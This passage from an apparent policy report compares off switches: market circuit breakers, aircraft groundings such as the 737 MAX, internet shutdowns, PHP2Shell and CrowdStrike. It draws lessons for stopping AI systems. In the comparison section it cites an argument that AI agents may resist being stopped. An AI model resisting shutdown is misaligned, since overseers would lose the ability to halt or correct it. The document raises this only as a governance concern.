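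The spacing of the triggers probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. After a first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day. In the United States, a fall of six points beyond the first trigger causes a second 15-minute pause, and a fall of 13 points beyond it closes the market. When American trading was halted in 1997, the triggers were close together, as in China, with less than three percentage points between them, and many in the industry believed that this spacing added to the selling.

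Better spacing may not remove the problem. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical model of a market in which volatility rises sharply as prices near a trigger, making a halt more likely. In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen also questioned whether so many pauses were necessary in March 2020, when the pandemic had given investors good reason to sell. A price trigger halts trading whether prices fall because of panic, a software fault or bad news that makes companies worth less.

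### Why markets can pause and restart

A US trading halt can stop nearly all the trading it needs to because shares trade through a limited number of known exchanges. In March 2020, each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and related securities and about 900,000 types of options contract. The index that triggers a halt is recalculated every second, and the exchanges receive the halt message automatically. The main weak point was the futures exchange in Chicago, where staff halted trading manually about a minute later, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began, whereas the damage from a physical accident can rarely be undone.

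Most investors can also tolerate a short pause, since exchanges already close every night and weekend. They still own their shares while trading is suspended, and the companies keep operating. An investor who needs cash urgently may suffer, which is a good reason to keep most halts to 15 minutes.

Trading restarts with an auction, in which each exchange matches the buying and selling orders it collected during the pause, so that trading can resume at a price based on many orders. In March 2020 every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Chicago exchange has since changed its rules so that index futures restart five minutes before shares, which gives investors an early indication of prices. The exchanges' shared data systems run tests of halts and reopenings four times a year.

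## Grounding aircraft, and the oversight that works between groundings

An exchange can halt trading midday without changing what investors own, but an aircraft in flight must land before it can stop safely. Aviation's off switch is therefore an order to keep aircraft on the ground or to land those already flying. Regulators seldom use it, and most of aviation's safety comes from continuous inspection, maintenance, training and investigation.

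### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The largest use of this off switch came after hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, began with the less disruptive kind of stop, holding flights bound for New York on the ground. The head of the FAA, Jane Garvey, extended the halt to every departure in the country at 9:26 a.m., according to the aviation news service AIN (2007). Aircraft that had not taken off were already safe, so the halt only delayed them.

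At 9:37 a third airliner hit the Pentagon, and at about 9:45 the FAA ordered all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. More than 4,500 were flying at the time, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), and the last commercial and private flights were down by 12:16 p.m. An average of about 30 aircraft landed each minute for two and a half hours, and each needed a suitable runway that it had enough fuel to reach. The first flights of the day from Europe were already arriving and could not turn back. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001* counts about 235 international flights that landed in Canada instead.

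The order to land worked because crews and controllers land aircraft every day. It could not make the hijackers of a fourth airliner land, and that plane crashed in Pennsylvania. Airports began to reopen on 13 September with stricter security, but small private aircraft were grounded for longer, and the FAA notes that the airports they use around Washington were still affected two decades later.

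### The software that pushed the nose down

Regulators can also ground one type of aircraft and leave the rest flying, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and further forward. Near a stall, when the nose points so high that the wings begin to lose lift, this made the control column feel lighter than the FAA's rules allow. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

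The FAA's review of the aircraft (2020) described how several features of MCAS made each other worse. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric switches, MCAS waited five seconds after they let go and then pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so repeated pushes could tilt it further than the pilots could counter by pulling on the control column.

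On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated its sensor, and nobody caught the mistake. Nine days later the FAA left the MAX in service and issued an emergency order for crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. The procedure used a pair of cutout switches on the console between the pilots. These disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, so they work as an off switch for MCAS. Boeing was to correct the software in the meantime.

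The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used those switches on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed. Just after take-off, a faulty sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the other showed about 15. The table shows the stabiliser setting from when MCAS first acted, about two minutes into the flight, using flight recorder data from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The setting was 4.6 before MCAS acted, and lower numbers push the nose further down.

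| Minutes and seconds after MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 0:12 | The pilots correct it electrically | 2.4 |
| 0:20 | MCAS pushes again | 0.4 |
| 0:28 | The pilots correct it again | 2.3 |
| 0:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:41 | MCAS sends a command, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
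| 1:54 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3:11 | Two brief electric corrections | 2.3 |
| 3:20 | MCAS pushes for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The recording ends less than half a minute later. All 157 people on board died.

The cutout switches worked as intended, since the command at 0:41 did not move the stabiliser. But switching off the motor left the stabiliser far from its original setting. The pilots' own electric switches used the same motor, so the cutout disabled them too and left a hand wheel as the only way to move the stabiliser. The Independent explains that the wheel failed because the aircraft was flying so fast. The engines had stayed near take-off power throughout. After pulling on the control columns for about two and a half minutes, the crew restored the electric power to use their own switches, which also reconnected MCAS.

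Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done differently. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) recounts how French and American investigators harshly criticised Ethiopia's final report, which called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed only Boeing. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, concluded that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, and pointed out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. Even so, a safeguard is weak if it works only when the crew does everything right within a few minutes, with several warnings sounding at once. The FAA later required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out a procedure.

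### Who grounded the MAX, and how it returned

China grounded its 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of those in service worldwide, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Indonesia, Singapore and others soon followed. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reports that Chinese officials felt the FAA and Boeing had for months been giving them evasive answers about the Lion Air crash. The European Union acted on 12 March and Canada early on 13 March. FlightGlobal observed that this left the American regulator as the only holdout.

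The FAA at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). It changed its mind later on 13 March, when satellite tracking data and wreckage from the site suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

China had considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months enough reason to ground it, while the FAA waited for evidence of a causal link. China's choice looks better under the stopping rule. A few days without the MAX would have done little harm compared with a third crash, and regulators could have lifted the ban quickly if the link had proved false. The FAA made its more serious mistake earlier, in November 2018, when it left the aircraft flying and relied on pilots to switch off a system it already knew was faulty. Each country can ban an aircraft from its own airspace, so one reluctant regulator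 could not keep the MAX flying worldwide.

The ban lasted 20 months. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in American history. By the end, Boeing had built 450 aircraft it could not deliver (*FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max*, Business Traveler USA, 2020).

The ban ended on 18 November 2020, but each MAX needed work before it could return to service. In a notice to other countries' regulators, the FAA (2020) listed the requirements: new flight control and display software, revised emergency procedures, rerouted stabiliser wiring, a test of the angle of attack sensors, and a flight to confirm that everything worked. American airline pilots also had to complete special training.

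The new MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and ignores both if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it cannot tilt the stabiliser beyond what the pilots can counter with the control column. A separate monitor detects faulty stabiliser commands and stops them automatically. The cutout switches remain, but the crew no longer has to reach them in time to survive.

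### Going back to the previous software

Five years later regulators dealt with a fault in a much larger fleet at far lower cost. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down for a few seconds without a command from the pilots, while the autopilot stayed on. The flight was reportedly a JetBlue service from Cancun to Newark (Scramble, *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, 2025). Airbus (2025) traced the weakness to a flight control computer running software version L104, which solar flares could disrupt. In the worst case the control surfaces on the tail could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

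ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) gives the scale of the problem in its title. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the earlier version, L103+, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day. From 29 November, no affected aircraft could carry passengers until an engineer had done the work. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

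Airbus estimated about three hours of work per aircraft, according to AeroMorning, though some older aircraft apparently needed new hardware (ch-aviation, 2025). The American version of the order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. Its estimated labour cost was $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the 550, excluding parts and cancelled flights.

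The only evidence for this order was one incident in which the pilots kept control and a preliminary finding that the computer was a possible contributing factor. Such weak evidence is enough when a stop causes little disruption, and here an earlier, working version was available. Boeing had no such fallback for the MAX. Every MAX flew with MCAS, and the aircraft would not have met the FAA's rules without it, so engineers had to design, test and certify a replacement while the fleet was grounded.

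Airbus had meant L104 as an improvement, and it reached thousands of aircraft before anyone found the weakness. Those aircraft flew with the fault for another 29 days after the incident before the order came. Returning to an earlier version need not be permanent. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original order in July, keeps the ban on L104 but accepts newer approved computers as well as the old version.

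### Safeguards between groundings

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, the manufacturer must show that its design meets detailed safety rules, and the regulator must certify the design. When a danger appears later, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, like the two A320 orders. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive. A directive can require an inspection, a new part or a change of procedure, so regulators have many options short of a grounding. If the danger is urgent, they can act before consulting the public.

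To decide when a directive is needed, the FAA collects reports from aircraft in service and compares them with hazard criteria it has set for each product. Its staff then estimate the risk and look for underlying causes, such as a failure in the manufacturer's procedures. The FAA can skip steps in an emergency, and it used this process in the week after the Lion Air crash.

Maintenance keeps each aircraft in the condition on which its certification depends. One bad repair can defeat a certified design, as the miscalibrated Lion Air sensor shows. The instructions for repairing these sensors now include a final independent check. Regulators also approve a list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The FAA made that list stricter for the MAX.

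In 1978, a flight from Denver ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, killing 10 people. Crew members had not made clear to the captain how little fuel was left. The accident inspired crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and speak up to superiors. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* describes this history and the confidential databases where aviation staff can report mistakes and near misses. These reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, but only if people trust that they will not suffer for making them.

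Under international rules, accident investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They also have unusually good evidence, such as the recorder from flight 302, which held 1,790 kinds of measurement covering about 73 hours of operation. The investigators' independence is less certain. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry, and the Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, while the American investigators came from the country where the aircraft was built. The rules allow for this by giving the countries involved a place in the inquiry, which is how the French and American objections to the Ethiopian report became public.

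The main trade association for airlines, IATA (2026), found that countries had completed investigation reports in line with their treaty obligations for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

### Accident rates

IATA calculates that there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by more than a third. The total number of accidents, most of which kill nobody, has changed less in relation to traffic. These are the figures from the full safety report by IATA (2026):

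| Period | Accidents | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 2024 | 54 | 1.42 | 7 |
| 2025 | 51 | 1.32 | 8 |
| Yearly average, 2021–2025 | 44 | 1.27 | 6 |
| Yearly average, 2016–2025 | 48 | 1.31 | 7 |

Fatal accidents are now so rare that it is hard to judge the trend from one year. The overall accident rate may also understate some of the improvement. IATA counts damage above $1 million as an accident and has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes less serious damage.

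It is hard to tell how much of the long decline in accidents is due to oversight. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But the audited airlines may have newer aircraft and use better airports. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the decline to technology and shows the lowest fatal accident rate for the newest generation of jets. Certification and accident reports helped shape that technology, so oversight and technology overlap as explanations.

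### Landings that pilots should abandon

Pilots have their own off switch for a bad landing, the go-around, in which they abandon the approach. Airline policy requires one if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height above the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that about 4% of approaches are unstable. Only about 3% of those end in a go-around. In every 10,000 approaches, then, about 400 are unstable and pilots abandon about 12 of them.

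*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) surveyed pilots and managers to find out why pilots were not following go-around criteria. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers were largely disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal.

Going around carries risks too. Pilots seldom do it, so they get little practice, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Continuing an unstable approach usually ends in a safe landing. If the same percentages held in 2025, airlines made about 1.5 million landings from approaches their pilots should have abandoned. Even if all 51 of the year's accidents had followed such an approach, that would be one accident in about 29,000 of these landings. A pilot who has landed safely from dozens of unstable approaches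 has learned from experience to disregard the rule.

The rule still matters because the rare bad outcome can be a disaster. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this is probably too high. They take the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing and assume a go-around would prevent 83% of them. The 83% figure comes only from runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and the share may be lower for other landing accidents, such as a tail striking the ground.

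The recommendations would tie the trigger more closely to actual danger. They include criteria that require fewer go-arounds from low-risk approaches, automatic cockpit warnings, and managers who set targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. If a trigger requires a stop too often, people learn to ignore it and may do so when the danger is real.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

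The World Economic Forum article argues that AI developers should borrow from aviation. It proposes licences for the people who build and operate AI systems, standard procedures, training in communication, and confidential databases for reporting failures. It is an opinion piece and does not test whether these measures would work for AI. The reporting database seems the easiest to transfer, because it requires only people willing to admit mistakes and someone to study them.

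Certification is a less encouraging model. The FAA can delegate parts of the work to outside organisations, and Boeing used this arrangement for the MAX. World of Aviation notes that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees. The US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the Lion Air crash. The emergency order that followed relied on pilots to recognise and counter the fault, so it gave little protection when they could not.

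Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA made all the compliance decisions on the new MCAS itself. Its review took more than 60,000 staff hours, roughly what 30 people could do in a year, for changes to one aircraft. AI developers, like Boeing, know far more about their systems than any regulator does. Independent verifiers for AI would need comparable time and access to avoid repeating the mistake of relying on the developer.

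Aircraft are also easier to oversee than AI. Airliners can't be copied as AI models can, and each has a serial number and a registered operator, which allowed the FAA to send its A320 order directly to all known American owners. A basic design may stay in service for decades, which gives investigators time to find its faults, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. An airliner also serves one purpose and its crashes are obvious, while a general-purpose AI model has many uses and some of its harms may never be noticed.

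Perez lists aircraft groundings among the legal precedents for stopping AI but argues that existing law does not fit AI agents, because control over them is divided and they may resist being stopped. MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections, but it followed a fixed rule and could not search for a way around the cutout switches.

Perez also examined forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified when a stopped system may resume, whereas the FAA listed the repairs, tests and training required before the MAX could fly again.

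The A320 order is the closest match for an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can return every user to an earlier version, perhaps within hours, if it has kept one that is safe and still does the work people need. If others have downloaded the model weights, no register shows who has them, and a directive cannot reach the copies.

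## Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Telephone companies, universities, banks, governments and cloud providers own these networks and agree to carry one another's traffic. No regulator can give orders to all of them, as the FAA can to American airlines, and nobody can switch off the whole internet. But a government can cut off its own country or part of it, and many do.

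### How Egypt disconnected itself

Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and within minutes routers around the world have a path to those addresses. If the network withdraws its announcement, the other networks delete the path. Its computers and cables still work, but traffic from outside no longer reaches them.

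The internet copes well with accidents because routers can usually send traffic around a failed network. Stopping it everywhere would require thousands of operators under different laws to withdraw their routes together. One country is much easier to disconnect, because a few licensed companies often carry nearly all its international traffic and must obey its government.

Large protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. The government blocked Twitter and then Facebook. Late on 27 January, with a bigger demonstration planned for the next day, it apparently ordered internet providers to close all their international connections. Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, called this step unprecedented. The times below come from a study of the outage summarised by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, and from CircleID (2011) and *Connectivity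 status for Egypt* (Eubanks, 2011).

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 22:12 | Egyptian networks start withdrawing their routes |
| 22:28 | The government's own website loses its route |
| 22:32 | About 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 address blocks have disappeared |
| 23:30 | Only 176 blocks remain, or 6% |
| 31 January, by 22:15 | Noor, a provider that had stayed connected, is gone too |
| 2 February, 09:29 | Routes start to return |
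| 09:56 | More than 2,500 blocks are back |

Egypt's large internet providers went offline one after another over about a quarter of an hour, which looks more like the result of a series of telephone calls than of a single switch. The shutdown worked because each company complied. Mobile networks also suspended service, and Vodafone said that Egyptian law required it to obey.

Some connections survived. The fibre-optic cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt kept working, so the shutdown had little effect on other countries. Noor was still announcing 83 routes after the other providers had gone offline. It was one of four companies connecting the Egyptian stock exchange (Schneider, 2011, *Egypt has left the internet*), which may be why it stayed up for four more days.

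Landline telephones also worked, and people used them to get around the shutdown. They used old modems to dial foreign internet providers, including a French one that offered free access. Google and Twitter set up telephone numbers that turned a caller's voice message into a public post. These methods were slow and reached few people, but they got news out of the country.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate covers only lost telecommunications and internet services. Businesses that needed a connection to take orders or payments also lost money, so the full cost was higher.

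The shutdown did not end the protests. They grew on 28 January, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places once the connections went down, perhaps because people had to go out to learn what was happening. But organisers had already planned large demonstrations for that day, so it is hard to know how much the shutdown contributed.

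### Do shutdowns achieve their aims?

Access Now, a digital rights group, tracks internet shutdowns with a coalition of other organisations. Its *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, shutdowns occurred in only 28 countries, according to The Wire. The Asia-Pacific region accounted for 195 of the 2025 total, and Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) counts 30 in Africa.

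The count includes blocks on individual communications platforms as well as complete blackouts, and a shutdown of one district counts the same as a shutdown of a whole country. Better detection may explain part of the long rise. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) note in *Rising repression meets global resistance* that the coalition started with about 70 organisations in 2016 and now has more than 366 members.

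Governments that shut down the internet usually say they want to restore order, stop false rumours or prevent cheating in exams. The Internet Society's running record, *Internet Shutdowns*, includes an Indian district that lost mobile and broadband service for almost seven days during local unrest. It also includes one of the largest shutdowns of 2025, in Tanzania, where widespread reports of a nationwide blackout began on 29 October, during a presidential and parliamentary election with more than 37 million registered voters.

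Protests broke out in Tanzania despite the blackout, and the authorities imposed a curfew on Dar es Salaam, the largest city. Connections returned after about five days. The UN human rights office later cited reports that hundreds of people had been killed. If the government wanted calm, the shutdown failed, but it made the killings harder to document at the time. Many videos became public only after people were back online.

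Research on other countries has produced similar findings. In a study of protests in India, Jan Rydzak found that shutdowns were associated with more violence, while peaceful protest changed less. One explanation is that peaceful protest takes more coordination than rioting. In Syria's civil war, Anita Gohdes found that the government killed more people around the time of network outages. Governments tend to cut connections when they already expect trouble, so neither study proves that shutdowns cause violence. But the studies give little support to the claim that shutdowns prevent it, and the Syrian findings suggest that a shutdown can help a government hide or carry out its own violence.

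The person who orders a shutdown may gain from silencing critics while the public is harmed. That person then has no more reason to end the shutdown than they had to avoid it. The Wire reports that 75 shutdowns from 2025 continued into 2026. In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate internet disruptions that violate human rights law and called on countries to stop them (Internet Society, 2026), but it cannot restore access.

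### The American "internet kill switch" bill

In June 2010 three US senators, Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which critics called an "internet kill switch". The bill would have set up a cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security. If the president declared a cyber emergency, the centre's director could order operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, to take emergency measures. These had to be the least disruptive measures feasible and would lapse after 30 days unless the president renewed them.

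The text did not mention shutting down the internet, but it did not clearly rule out disconnecting parts of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, feared that the powers would "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). The group's main concern was that the new centre's powers were ambiguous, according to the Internet Governance Project (2010). An earlier Senate bill gave critics reason to be suspicious. It would have explicitly allowed the government to order disconnections, but its sponsors removed that power because it was so unpopular (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2011).

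Lieberman replied in a statement to the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the president already had such a power, to the extent that a kill switch was technically feasible. Dark Reading's *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch* quotes a security expert, Alan Paller, who agreed and thought the bill only authorised nationally coordinated filtering of the kind that internet providers do every day.

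Both were referring to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Paller cited part (c), which lets the president close radio stations and take control of them in a war, disaster or other national emergency. Part (d), which Congress added after the attack on Pearl Harbor, lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Most internet traffic travels by cable, so part (d) probably matters more. No president has used the section to shut down the internet, and no court has decided how far it would apply.

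Lieberman had a point that the existing power under section 706 is broad and has few safeguards, while his bill had time limits. But his bill would also have applied in peacetime, and critics thought it defined an emergency poorly. The breadth of section 706 is a reason to narrow it, but the bill left it in place.

The committee added limits on the emergency powers and then approved the bill unanimously on 24 June 2010, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010). One amendment required congressional approval for measures lasting more than 120 days. The full Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when the session ended that year.

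The sponsors were preparing to reintroduce the bill when Egypt went offline. On 1 February 2011, with Egypt still disconnected, they issued a statement denying that they wanted a kill switch. Free Press (2011), a campaign group, answered that the bill still had a vague definition of an emergency and no effective checks and balances. The version they introduced later that month explicitly barred any federal official from shutting down the internet, and it let companies go to court to challenge being listed as critical infrastructure. It never became law either, and section 706 is still in force.

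### The Morris worm

The internet faced its first major emergency in 1988, when it was small enough for many of its administrators to know one another. On 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It got in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but about one time in seven it installed another anyway. Copies accumulated until the machines were too slow to use. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected.

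Many administrators disconnected their computers, and the US military cut the links between its own network and the research network. This protected machines that were still clean but slowed recovery, because programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and other universities were e-mailing fixes over the same network the worm used, and the disconnected sites could not receive them. Within hours, a friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the disruption delayed it for more than a day.

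Later that month the Pentagon's research agency set up a permanent response centre, now called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. It gave administrators a telephone hotline and a place to report flaws, which they had lacked during the emergency. The centre had no power to disconnect anyone. Its founders had concluded that the internet needed better communication in a crisis. Many countries and companies have since created similar teams.

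### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The internet's response system faced a much larger test in 2026. Researchers found two flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-finished data, which PHP would later treat as valid. In the second, a badly timed error could make PHP reuse memory from an earlier visitor's request.

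The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the fixes were delayed. A developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons written by other programmers. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of resources. The team has started to allow majority decisions.

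On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported that the memory problem was exploitable. The Foundation prepared patches in secret and gave large hosting companies early access so that they could protect their customers before attackers learned the details. It planned to publish the patches on 22 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the flaws' reference numbers leaked and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The Foundation released the patches on 21 October, a day early. It did not release them immediately after the leak because Linux distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to install them.

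Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain advised site owners to update immediately or go offline until they could, and the Dutch agency took its own site down (The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026)). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked known forms of the attack as a stopgap.

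Many organisations switched off their own sites. McElroy (2026) reports that Britain ordered dozens of official websites offline and that the BBC also took precautions. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems until it could patch them, which left some readers temporarily unable to open parts of Wikipedia, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). The Netherlands switched off DigiD, the login that residents use for government services, and Finland took down all of its government's public online services, according to the Japanese site ITmedia (2026).

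Going offline was fairly safe for these organisations. An attacker cannot break into a website through a disconnected server, and most visitors can wait a few hours. Disconnecting DigiD was more disruptive because so many other services depend on it. But each owner could weigh the disruption for itself, and a site that had already installed the patch could stay online. One order to disconnect every PHP server would have taken down most of the web, including sites that were already safe and some that were distributing the patch.

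Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The expected wave of mass break-ins did not follow, but early patching and temporary shutdowns may have prevented it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits much of the outcome to the secret preparation and some to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. With attacks already under way and a patch due within hours, a short shutdown seems a reasonable precaution for a site holding sensitive data.

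The Foundation patched only the four newest branches of PHP, although officials warned that versions going back to PHP 5, from 2004, could be vulnerable. Automatic updates for WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, did not update the PHP it runs on, so site owners had to find out who was responsible for that. One of the October fixes was incomplete, and the project repaired it in November along with other critical flaws, seven in all (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Nobody can force the remaining owners to update, and Whittaker expects patching to continue for some time.

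### Who keeps the internet working

The internet's safety depends on several groups, none of which is in charge. Standards bodies, chiefly the Internet Engineering Task Force, write the technical rules that let networks work together, but they cannot make anyone adopt a safer rule. Networks originally accepted one another's route announcements largely on trust, so a mistaken or dishonest network could divert traffic meant for someone else. In 2012 the Task Force published a way to check that a network is entitled to announce its addresses, but it took more than a decade to cover even half of the internet's routes. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the check would have been far easier to introduce when the internet had a few hundred networks.

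Network operators have the most direct control. They can filter an attack, cut off an infected customer or refuse to carry another network's traffic. This can stop one source quickly, but it can't stop the source's owners from starting again elsewhere. In November 2008 two companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose servers controlled a large share of the world's junk e-mail. Junk e-mail fell by more than half almost overnight, but it returned to its old level within about four months because the senders had moved to other hosts.

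Response teams collect reports of flaws, warn the people affected and coordinate repairs, as the PHP agencies did. Most teams can only advise private companies. Courts can compel people to act, but they work slowly. In 1990 a court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. In 2010 another American court let Microsoft cut off 277 web addresses that criminals were using to control infected computers.

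Courts can also restrain governments. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the authorities may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must publish their orders, which lets people challenge them. Indian authorities have continued to order many shutdowns, so the ruling has limited their power less in practice than in law. In Egypt, a court fined Mubarak and two members of his former government for the 2011 shutdown, but a higher court overturned the fines in 2018.

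### The comparison with AI

The internet's history is a good argument against giving one official an off switch for AI. A government that could switch off a popular AI service might do so before an election or during protests and call it a safety measure. Egypt and Tanzania show that this concern is realistic. If a shutdown requires many independent companies to cooperate, some may refuse or delay, which gives users time to find alternatives. The disputes over the American bill also suggest some safeguards: a clear definition of an emergency, a requirement to use the least disruptive measure, an expiry date, and court review.

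The lack of central control also causes problems that the public has come to accept. Americans alone reported $16.6 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2024. Criminals move to new hosts, old software stays unpatched, and organisations on which most of the web depends struggle to pay for a few developers. Nobody can end these problems, and a system in which they persist may be a poor model for a technology whose worst failures could be much more serious. People repair the internet's failures after they happen, which works for a hacked website but not for an irreversible disaster.

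A switch for a frontier model that runs only in its developer's data centres would not face the technical obstacle that a central internet switch does. It could still be abused, and that risk may be greater because the switch would work.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more like PHP in that the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Some users of these models may be even less willing to update than website owners are. Most website owners want security flaws fixed, but someone who uses an AI model for fraud or hacking has a reason to keep the old version.

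## Outages of software that many organisations share

During the PHP emergency, each website's owner could decide whether to go offline. Organisations that share a piece of software have no such choice when it fails, and users of an AI system would have none if its developer or a government switched it off. Accidental outages are therefore some of the best evidence of the harm that deliberately shutting down a widely used system would do.

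### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends it small files describing new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty file to Windows computers. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program that checks these files had let the error through.

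CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

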